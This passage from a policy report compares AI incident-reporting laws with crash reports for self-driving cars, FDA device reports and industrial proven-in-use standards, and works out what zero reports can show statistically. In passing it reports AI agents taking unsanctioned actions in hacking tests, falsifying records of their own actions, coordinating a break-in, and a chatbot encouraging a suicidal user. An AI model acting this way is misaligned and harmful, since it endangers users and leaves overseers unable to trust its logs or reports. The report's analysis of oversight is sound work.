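The reporting deadlines most naturally run from the complaint. It contains only allegations, but quotations in which the model encourages the user would give the company grounds for a reasonable suspicion under the Code. They might also support the "reasonable belief" that starts New York's deadline. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on 20 September, because SB 53 does not define discovery.

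The newspaper story is a weaker basis for starting the deadline. Signatories of the Code have to review media reports, but a story that neither quotes the conversations nor identifies the account may not tell the company enough. Yet if the deadline runs from the complaint, the AI Office may hear of the death six months late, while other people at risk keep using the same model. If the family never looks at the conversations, the company may never have anything to report.

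Adam's Law, California's newest chatbot law, addresses part of this problem. Governor Newsom signed the law, which is named after Raine, on 10 September 2026, and OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). From 1 July 2027, an operator that knows a child user has died or engaged in serious self-harm must notify a parent, if practicable and not already done, and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years (text reproduced in CalMatters, 2026). This could preserve evidence that a company might otherwise delete, but the rule does not require the operator to tell any authority.

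The rule is also ambiguous. It applies when the operator knows of the death or self-harm "based on" the child's conversations, and "based on" could refer to either how the operator knows or why the child came to harm. On the first reading, the rule will almost never apply to a death, because a conversation can show that a child intends to die but will rarely show that the child has died.

Another part of the law may do more to shorten the delay. It requires operators that allow child users to give the public a way to report child safety incidents to the operator. A parent or school could send a report within days of a death, and that report could start the deadlines under the other laws long before anyone files a lawsuit. An earlier draft would have had the attorney general collect complaints from the public, according to a California Legislature analysis. The state would then have heard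 of such deaths without depending on the company.

### Counting crisis referrals

California's earlier law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires yearly totals instead of reports on single events. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, but its reporting duty begins on 1 July 2027. Operators must then tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred a user to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline, in the preceding calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) also requires operators to describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts, and it bars personal information about users from the reports. The Office must publish data from the reports, whereas California keeps incident reports under SB 53 confidential.

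SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that this definition is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. OpenAI could cite a California Legislature analysis that contrasts ChatGPT with products marketed as companions, but the law's definition does not depend on how a product is marketed. Adam's Law leaves the yearly report in place.

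The total counts referrals, not people. If every prompt to seek help that OpenAI describes in the Raine case had been a crisis referral, Raine alone would have added more than 100 to the total, which would not have included his death. A chatbot that fails to recognise a suicidal user issues no referral, so its worst failures lower the total. A higher total could mean that more people used the chatbot, that it became better at detecting distress, or that more of its users were in distress. The law does not require the operator to report how many users it had, what the chatbot said after a referral, or whether anyone sought help.

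An earlier version of the bill would have required counts of how often operators detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot brought up the subject, according to another California Legislature analysis. The second count would have measured part of the chatbot's own conduct. The final law omits both counts and the regular independent audits. It requires operators to measure suicidal ideation with "evidence-based methods", but not to report the results. ArcaMax reports that several child safety and advocacy groups withdrew their support late in the session, and that the reporting provision particularly concerned them.

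In October 2025 OpenAI voluntarily published an estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users express suicidal intent in a given week, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. With more than 800 million weekly users, that was at least 1.2 million people. In February 2026 OpenAI put its weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new percentage, and it appears not to have published one since. If the share has stayed the same, at least 1.35 million people now express suicidal intent to ChatGPT each week.

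If ChatGPT gave each of these people one crisis referral a week, it would issue about 70 million a year worldwide. SB 243 does not specify whether operators should count only users in California, so the reported total could be far smaller. Even then, a few hundred deaths would not visibly change the total.

OpenAI's percentage is more informative than a total because it accounts for the number of users. But it depends on the company's own method of detecting suicidal intent, and it can miss people who hide their plans. The weekly figures also cannot be added up over a year, because the same person may be counted in many weeks.

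The percentage also does not measure how ChatGPT affects its users. Among 900 million people, many will die by suicide in a year whatever a chatbot tells them, and some may survive because it persuaded them to call someone. To learn whether the chatbot raises or lowers the risk, researchers would have to know which users died and compare them with similar people who did not use it. Neither SB 243 nor OpenAI's figures provide that information.

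## Crash reports for self-driving cars and injury reports for medical devices

The AI reporting laws are too new to have produced data that outsiders can study, but two older American reporting duties already cover products that contain AI. Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes of self-driving cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Makers of medical devices have had to report deaths and injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since the 1980s. Both agencies publish much of what they receive, and both warn against treating the reports as a measure of safety.

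### Which crashes a company must report

NHTSA imposes its reporting duty through an order to named companies. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers firms that make vehicles or driving software and firms that operate self-driving cars. The order applies to two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A Level 2 driver assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer, brake and accelerate, but a human must pay attention throughout.

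A crash is reportable only if the system was on during the crash or at some point in the 30 seconds before it. The deadline depends on the outcome, and an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 changed several of the rules:

| Outcome of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or someone taken to hospital | 5 days (before: 1 day) | 5 days (before: 1 day) |
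| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days (before: 1 day) | 5 days (before: 1 day) |
| An airbag deploys | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | No report (before: 5 days) |
| Damage probably above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the self-driving car hit something or was the only vehicle | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
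| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the self-driving car | No report (before: monthly) | No report |

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a 2026 filing that puts the number of named companies at 106, gives the reasons for the longer deadline. Companies had to keep staff available at weekends to meet the one-day limit, but NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. This also matters for New York's 72-hour deadline for AI incidents, because a fast report is of little use if nobody at the authority is ready to act on it.

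The amendment also ended the monthly statements that companies had to file when they had nothing to report. NHTSA expects the amendment as a whole to cut paperwork from about 31,300 hours a year to 19,200. But if a company now files nothing, the agency cannot tell from its records whether the company looked for crashes and found none or did not look.

The five days start when a company receives "notice", which NHTSA defines much more broadly than the AI laws define awareness or discovery. A news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit is enough if it alleges the relevant facts, even if the company has not verified them. Under a rule like this, in the invented example of a chatbot death, the newspaper story would probably have started the reporting period in March, six months before the family's complaint arrived. The drawback is that some first reports are incomplete or wrong. A company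 must send an update if it receives important new information, but it does not have to look for any.

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### Counts that cannot rank companies

NHTSA's analysts counted 1,493 separate crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which an automated driving system was on (Wiacek 2026, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*). Espeland (2026) presented the same figure for NHTSA, with a slide noting that the agency was making no safety claims. NHTSA now expects companies to report about 5,400 such crashes a year, and about 3,700 with Level 2 systems, though it called the second number a high estimate. The rise could simply reflect more driving by more cars.

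Crash counts by company are easy to misread. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined the reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. The three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund. After removing duplicates and unsuitable cases, they had 736 crashes: 488 involving Waymo, 141 involving its former rival Cruise, 53 involving Zoox and 54 involving other companies. Waymo had the most crashes, but it was also running a large and fast-growing service. Nobody can say whether Zoox's 53 crashes were many or few for the distance its cars drove, because the order does not require companies to report mileage and only Waymo published enough mileage data.

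The same problem affects newer services. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reports eight crashes in the two months since Tesla launched its driverless taxi.

Companies also differ in what share of their crashes they detect. A robotaxi has many sensors and can send data to its operator immediately, while the maker of a privately owned car with Level 2 assistance may hear about a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with better data may therefore report more crashes because it knows about more of them. If a regulator or a newspaper ranked companies by these counts, a carmaker could improve its position by collecting less data.

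Redactions make it harder to correct for any of this. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. Nearly all the narratives that Teoh and colleagues read had some text blacked out, and a few were entirely blacked out. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026), Hill and Parkinson asked how much the public can learn from such records. FSD is Tesla's more advanced driver assistance system.

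Even a fairly full report leaves gaps. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from Atlanta in September 2026. At 3.46 a.m., a car ran into the back of a Waymo stopped at a red light, and a Waymo passenger alleged a moderate injury. The public version omits the day and the street, so a researcher would have trouble matching it with a police record. Waymo filed it as a monthly report, presumably because nobody went to hospital.

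The same crash can also appear in more than one report. Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 records described 977 incidents, because companies had filed updates and two firms sometimes reported the same crash. General Motors, for example, duplicated the reports of Cruise, which it owned. The 2025 amendment removed most of the duty to report twice. NHTSA wrote in an earlier report that the overall number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric".

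The reports are much more useful to NHTSA for finding defects, which is the purpose of the order. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes how the agency identified 16 crashes of cars using Avride's self-driving software. Some cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, and others had failed to slow down for stopped ones. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026, and in August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to update their software. The agency could see that the cars were making similar mistakes without knowing how far they had driven. Avride replied that its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage, which may be true, but nobody can confirm it from the crash reports alone.

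### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, so others can calculate its crash rates as well. Waymo divides the number of crashes in its reports to NHTSA by the distance its cars have driven without a human driver, which was 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. The comparison rates for human drivers come from police records and official traffic estimates for the same areas.

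Waymo then adjusts the human figures by excluding freeways, giving more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, and allowing for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. After these adjustments, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.67, or 82% fewer, regardless of who was at fault. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 injury crashes, compared with roughly 1,020 at the human rate. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, Waymo reports a reduction of 95%, or 55 fewer crashes.

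Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, although its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the underlying data. The IIHS study is a useful check because it handles unreported human crashes differently. Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes from Waymo's figure instead of raising the human one. They read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, and at least two of the three authors had to agree. Only 159 of the 736 crashes passed, even with the doubtful ones included. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives the breakdown: 89 involved Waymo, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies.

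Of Waymo's 89 crashes, 64 happened without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities, or 68% fewer. The statistical uncertainty puts the reduction between 60% and 75%. For injury crashes alone, the two studies reach almost the same percentage from very different rates:

| | Waymo's comparison | Teoh and colleagues |
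|---|---|---|
| Period | To June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |

Waymo's rate for human drivers is about two and a half times the rate in the IIHS study. The allowance for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from the weighting by district, since dense city streets have more crashes and the IIHS study averaged over whole urban areas. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate for human drivers is 6.71 and the IIHS rate is 1.27. Even with the figures least favourable to Waymo, 0.67 for its cars and the IIHS rate of 1.49 for human drivers, the rate for its cars is about 55% lower. This comparison is rough because the periods and areas do not match.

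The studies have weaknesses that more miles will not fix. Both rely on Waymo for mileage and crash descriptions. Nearly half of the cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt, which makes injury comparisons more favourable to Waymo. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer crashes than humans does not make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo has compared its cars with a sober, attentive driver in particular traffic conflicts, but it says the mileage needed to calculate such a driver's crash rate is not readily available.

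More miles reduce the problem of small samples. In Austin, the IIHS study found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than human drivers', but that figure was based on only two Waymo crashes. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes.

None of this applies to other companies. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require standardised mileage figures from all of them, broken down by month, location and whether a human was supervising. They also say that reading every narrative by hand will become unsustainable as the fleets grow. In May 2026, shortly before their study appeared, NHTSA decided to leave the order unchanged.

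### Near misses on the freeway

Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. Three of the company's cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). In a separate case on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV called their repeated entries into work zones "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then paused its freeway rides in other states too.

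Waymo says that there were no collisions or injuries. If so, the order did not require it to report to NHTSA, because the order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death. If one of the cars had broken a traffic barrier, Waymo would probably have had to report the crash, even if the barrier cost less than $1,000. A car that drove among road workers without hitting anything would not appear in the data, although it might have come much closer to killing someone.

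The closures followed similar incidents in May, after which the DMV had imposed a restriction. The DMV found that the pattern had continued despite Waymo's corrective steps. Crash reports could not have revealed this pattern because the incidents involved no crashes.

Waymo's record with school buses has the same gap. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, after people had documented its cars driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of occurred after Waymo said it had fully installed the fix. The agency began reviewing 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026. Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, so its cars can fail to stop for school buses even with an 82% reduction in injury crashes.

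NHTSA can investigate events that are not crashes, and did so here, but it relies on other sources to learn about them. Bystanders, cameras and police officers can observe cars on public roads, but when an AI agent nearly does serious damage inside a company's network, the company may be the only one that knows.

### What Cruise left out

The crash reports are also reliable only if the companies are honest. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

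Cruise's written report to NHTSA the next day described the collision but left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise later hired, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials that day. In several of those meetings, staff tried to show the full video over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging aloud. The firm blamed bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators.

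The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the DMV the whole video on 3 October. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide.

The fines came later and were small, totaling about $2.1 million. California's utilities regulator settled with Cruise for $112,500. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept closer supervision of its reporting. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Losing its permits did far more damage to Cruise, whose business was driverless taxis. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

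The omission would not have changed the statistics, because the crash counts as one crash with an injured pedestrian whether or not the report mentions the dragging. But the missing sentence described the most important fault, which was that the car did not recognise that a person was underneath it and started moving again. Without that sentence, engineers could have fixed the car's response to the first impact and left that fault in place.

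Regulators could find out what happened because the car had recorded a video and several agencies were asking about the same event. California's SB 53 does not require a developer to hand over logs, so a report might look complete if it described how a model entered another company's servers but left out that the model then tried to hide the intrusion.

### Deaths, injuries and malfunctions in medical devices

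The FDA's rules for medical devices cover software as well as hardware, so they already apply to AI that reads scans or measures heart rhythms. They divide the work of reporting between manufacturers and hospitals:

| Event | Manufacturer | Hospital or similar facility |
|---|---|---|
| Death that the device may have caused or contributed to | Tells the FDA within 30 days | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days |
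| Serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to | Tells the FDA within 30 days | Tells the manufacturer within 10 working days |
| Malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again | Tells the FDA within 30 days | No duty |
| Event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | Tells the FDA within 5 working days | No separate duty |

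The rule on malfunctions requires manufacturers to report near misses, which the AI laws do not. If an infusion pump's software calculates ten times the right dose and a nurse notices in time, the manufacturer must normally report it. The bank that caught its credit model's error in testing had no comparable duty under the EU AI Act. The FDA's rules also count user error as a way a device can contribute to harm, whereas the European Commission's draft guidance excludes some user errors.

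A hospital that learns a device has seriously injured a patient must tell the manufacturer, and this can start the manufacturer's 30-day reporting deadline. Individual doctors and patients can report voluntarily. In the EU too, most reports about AI in medical devices fall under the rules for devices, not Article 73.

The FDA receives more than two million medical device reports a year and puts many of them in a public database called MAUDE. It warns users not to calculate how often a problem occurs from these reports alone, or to use them to compare devices or track changes over time. Some events go unreported, and some reports are incomplete, inaccurate or unverified. A report does not prove that the device caused the harm, and the database does not record how often doctors use each device. Some manufacturers may also combine similar malfunctions in one summary report, so the number of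 entries can be lower than the number of malfunctions reported.

The medical device reports have much the same gaps as the crash data, although their reporting system is more than 35 years older. Decades of reporting have not by themselves produced a measure of exposure.

### AI devices in the FDA's data

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2025) linked 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared to 943 reports in the database from 2010 to 2023. That averages little more than one report per device over 14 years. Most of the reports concerned two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, so hundreds of devices had no reports.

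An unsafe device may have no reports because its errors are hard to notice. If AI software and the radiologist both miss a small tumour, the patient may not be diagnosed until a year later, and nobody may think to check what the software marked on the first scan. But someone whose glucose monitor gives an absurd reading can test again within minutes. The concentration of reports in two products may therefore reflect how easily users notice errors as much as how often the errors occur.

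Babic and colleagues found that many reports lacked important information and that some put events in the wrong category. They conclude that the system is insufficient for assessing the safety and effectiveness of AI devices. One reason is that it is better suited to devices that break than to devices that gradually become less accurate. A model may perform worse because a hospital's patients differ from those in its training data, or because the link between a symptom and a disease has changed since training. Neither problem necessarily produces a distinct event to report.

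The FDA's definition of a malfunction adds to the difficulty. A device malfunctions if it fails to meet its performance specifications or otherwise does not work as intended. If a manufacturer states that its software finds 90% of tumours of a certain kind, it could argue that one missed tumour is not a malfunction, because the software may still be performing as specified. Software that misses 20 out of 100 probably has malfunctioned, but a hospital would discover this only by following up all 100 patients and comparing their diagnoses with the software's results. A missed tumour that led to a death or serious injury could be reportable even without a malfunction, provided someone connected the harm to the software's error.

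## What a set of mandatory reports could show about safety

Wei and Heim list estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of incident information. An insurer would need to know how often an AI system fails, but the car and device data show that incident reports alone are not enough to work this out. Engineers who build safety equipment for industrial plants have strict rules about when a record of past operation counts as evidence, and those rules are a useful test of the AI reporting duties.

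### When past operation counts as evidence

The rules belong to IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical reactor that overheats. The standard grades these functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. A plant operator who wants to use a familiar component that nobody has assessed under the standard can argue that it is "proven in use". The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the requirements for this argument "very demanding".

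Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, trace the requirements back to ordinary statistics. The past record is a sample of how the component behaves, so it has to be a good sample. Together with the evidence that the 61508 Association asks for, this gives four main conditions:

- The component has stayed the same version. After a bug fix, it usually counts as a different component.
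- The past conditions of use are similar to the future ones.
- Someone has recorded all the time in use, and when each unit was out of service.
- People can observe every failure and do record it, keeping dangerous failures apart from safe ones.

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, shows why the conditions of use matter. Its engineers had reused guidance software that worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket accelerated much faster horizontally, which produced a number the software could not handle, and the main and backup computers both crashed.

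Conditions of use can also change because people get better at using a machine. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its software faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so their early use of the machine was poor evidence about what would happen later. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had run for about 50,000 hours without an accident before the first overdose, when even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, would have required 300,000.

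Few companies have records this good. *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (Ladkin, 2013) reported that most specialists thought it implausible that companies would have the necessary data even for SIL 2. *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (Ladkin, 2013) adds that the records must be truthful, and Cruise's first crash report to the car safety regulator was not. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2016) sets out how to make the argument for existing software, but only for SIL 1 and SIL 2. IEC (2026) has revised the annex on proven in use in a new edition of one part of the standard, and voting on that edition closed on 13 November.

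### The AI duties against the four conditions

None of the AI reporting duties meets all four conditions, and the American ones barely touch them:

| Condition | EU Code of Practice, for the largest models | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Same version | The report identifies the model | The report does not have to name the model |
| Similar conditions of use | The report gives the chain of events, and a separate safety report describes how people use the model | The report states only whether the incident involved internal use |
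| Recorded exposure | Not in the report | Not in the report |
| Failures detected and reported | Signatories must search some sources, but most failures fall below the harm threshold | No express duty to search, and a narrower definition |

The first condition is especially hard for AI developers to meet because they replace or adjust their leading models every few months. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) points out that the standard requires identical software and a long record of use, for example a year or more. A developer that retrained its model every quarter would never complete a record that long.

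AI developers can accumulate operating hours faster than makers of industrial equipment because they can run many copies of a model at once. Ten thousand copies of an agent would complete 300,000 hours of operation in 30 hours, while a single device would take 34 years. But a record from one weekend can't show harm that builds up slowly, such as the effect of months of conversation on a lonely user. The copies also share the same flaws and may all be doing similar work that weekend.

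A developer could argue that a new version is similar enough to the old one for the old record to count. That may be reasonable for a small adjustment, but combining versions can hide large differences. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of the British government's hacking test, or about 8%. Anthropic reported that its own model did so in nine of 43 runs. If the two counts are consistent, the rate was 21% for Anthropic's model and about 1% for OpenAI's, both far from the combined 8%.

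The fourth condition is harder to meet for an AI model than for a pump or a valve. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. They add that there is no reliable scientific way to minimise this. Some of the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 breach falsified records of their own actions, so a developer's logs may be incomplete even if the developer is honest.

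### What zero reports can rule out

Suppose people use a system n times, independently of one another, and it never fails. The failure rate p might still be above zero, because the users may have been lucky. The usual method is to find the rate at which a run of luck this long would have only a 5% chance. Any higher rate would make the clean record even less likely, so this is the 95% upper bound. If people report only a share c of failures, the chance that one use leads to a report is cp instead of p:

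(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

(1 − cp)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / (nc)

The first line explains the 300,000 hours. Three divided by 300,000 is one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, the highest rate that SIL 1 allows for a function in continuous use. The second line shows what happens to a million agent tasks with no reported failures:

| Share of failures reported | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Equivalent to at most |
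|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 per million tasks | One failure in about 333,000 tasks |
| 5% | 60 per million tasks | One failure in about 17,000 tasks |
| Unknown | No useful bound | Anything |

If each failure had a 5% chance of being reported, there could have been 60 failures and no reports. The chance of all 60 going unreported is about 5%.

Monitoring a small share of tasks is much less of a problem than not knowing the share. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of the incidents it disclosed. If a company monitors a random 20% of a million tasks with a monitor that would catch every failure in that sample, and it finds none, the upper bound on the failure rate is 15 per million. If the monitor would catch only half of the failures in the sample, the bound is 30 per million. A company that has tested its monitor can calculate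 either bound.

By the same formula, a company with one reported failure may have better evidence of safety than a company with none. After one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7. For example, two companies might each have run their agents on a million tasks. The first detects and reports 80% of failures and has reported one, so its bound is about 6 per million. The second reports 5% and has reported none, so its bound is 60 per million, although it would rank as safer by number of reports.

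Both lines assume that the uses are independent, but AI agents can easily violate that assumption. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the same attack after exchanging messages. A million tasks by agents that influence one another may amount to far fewer than a million independent trials.

The second line also assumes that each failure has its own chance of being reported. But a company's lawyers may decide once that a certain kind of event does not meet the legal definition, and c is then zero for every later event of that kind.

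### A zero in California's first report

From 1 January 2027 the California Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first report could well contain no incidents, and a company or politician might present it as proof that frontier models are safe.

A count of zero reports would not include the number of tasks (n) or the share of incidents that developers noticed and reported (c). Suppose, for illustration, that the developers covered by the law ran a billion agent tasks in 2026 and reported no critical safety incidents. If they noticed and reported every such incident, the upper bound on the rate would be 3 per billion tasks. If they noticed and reported only 5% of them, it would be 60 per billion. Nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks they ran, and probably nobody knows what share of incidents they noticed and reported.

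Even with both numbers, the bound would apply only to events that meet the law's definition. The state decided that the Hugging Face breach did not meet it, so there could be any number of similar break-ins even if the count were zero. The count would also leave out incidents that had been reported to the Office but not yet reviewed, and those that developers had not yet discovered. Lemieux and Abouzeid quote OpenAI's statement that its review of "petabytes of agent activity logs" would take months.

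A count of zero reports would be stronger evidence of safety if every developer had to confirm that it had looked for incidents and say how much of its models' activity it had searched.

### Estimating what nobody reported

One way to estimate the reporting probability is to compare two independent lists of the same kind of event. Biologists count fish this way. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch carries a mark, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake.

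Suppose developers report 20 incidents in a year, outside researchers find 15, and five appear on both lists. The developers reported a third of the incidents that the researchers found. If they also reported a third of all incidents, the total is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. The two lists contain 30 different incidents, so about 30 more are on neither. This also gives an estimate of one third for the missing c, the share of all incidents that developers report.

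The estimate is rough because there are so few incidents. One more match between the lists would lower it to 50, and one fewer would raise it to 75.

The larger problem is that the method works only if being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Dramatic incidents tend to appear on both, because journalists notice them and companies cannot easily keep quiet about them. Outsiders' discoveries can also prompt developers to report. OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had taken over a German wiki until researchers had published the case. Either effect adds matches and makes the estimate too low. If five more of the developers' 20 reports had followed the outsiders' discoveries, there would be 10 matches and the estimate would be 30. The lists would then contain 25 different incidents, so only about five would seem to be missing.

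The estimate will instead be too high if outsiders and a developer's staff each look where the other cannot, because there will be few matches. Outsiders mostly find traces on public websites, while staff see what happens on the company's own network. The estimate also leaves out any incident that neither group could detect.

Two incident lists can look independent but share the same gaps. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched two public databases for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Both databases collect news stories, so an incident that no journalist covers is missing from both. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' financial filings, adds that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. These companies are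 also the most likely to have staff who file reports.

A better second list would come from evidence that developers do not control. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe such a list by the research laboratory Transluce, which used public records to move the date of the earliest known activity of this kind from May 2026 back to March, and possibly to November 2025. For the comparison to work, outsiders would have to give their list to an authority before publishing it, so that developers could not copy from it. The authority would also have to match incidents across the two lists itself, because California's published totals will not identify individual incidents.

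### What GovAI's recommendations would add

In September 2026 GovAI made seven recommendations for improving incident reporting, mainly so that investigators and other developers could learn from what goes wrong. Most of them would also help with the engineers' conditions:

| Recommendation | What it would improve | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | The record would include failures that caused no harm | How many near misses nobody noticed |
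| Include training, evaluation and internal use | The record would cover the settings of most known incidents of 2026 | Whether models behave the same way for customers |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | The record would be more truthful | What happened in the many smaller cases |
| Make it easier to attribute agents | Victims could trace an agent, and researchers could match two lists | Which version it was, unless the label includes it |
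| Specify what data developers must preserve | Someone could find missed failures later | Whether anyone searches the data |
| Test legal protection for candid, early reports | Companies would probably report more | What share they report |
| Require plans to fix failures, check on them and share the lessons | Authorities would know when a system changed | Whether the failure became rarer |

Being able to trace an agent to its developer may matter more than it first appears. Hugging Face could have called OpenAI days earlier if the agents that attacked it had carried a reliable identifier. An outsider who finds a strange message on a website also needs to know whose agent left it before they can tell whether a developer has already reported it.

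The seven recommendations do not include having developers report exposure. If governments adopted them all, authorities would receive many more and better reports but still could not calculate the rate of incidents per unit of exposure. They might mistake the increase in reports for a decline in safety.

If people use chatbots more, a count of incidents can make them look more dangerous even as the rate of bad responses falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and about 12 million in 2025. The number of these conversations in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60% to about a third.

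The estimate is uncertain because no public source contains the necessary numbers. The researchers combined user counts and market shares with OpenAI's own figures, and assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. They also applied OpenAI's test results on especially challenging conversations to all conversations of this kind, so their totals for bad responses are probably too high. They calculated a 59% chance that use grew while the rate of harm fell, and a 32% chance that the data cannot establish the trend. They could not classify the trend when they applied the method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams.

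Developers could report exposure far more accurately than outsiders can estimate it, but a law would have to specify the unit. A "task" may be a ten-second question or a week of programming, and a company could lower its reported failure rate by splitting long jobs into short ones. Hours of operation are harder to manipulate, but a faster agent has more opportunities to do damage in each hour.

Reports would also need to divide up the total, because tasks without internet access, like most of those Anthropic searched, cannot lead to a break-in. A useful report would therefore give the hours for each model version, separated by use (testing, internal work or customers) and by whether the agents had internet access. It would also state what share of those hours the developer monitored. Developers do not have these numbers for open models that people run on their own computers.

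### Near misses in American aviation

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a confidential scheme run by NASA, has collected reports of near misses in American aviation for half a century. It began after the crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, an incident at United Airlines that October had foreshadowed the crash, but United had shared information about it only within the company.

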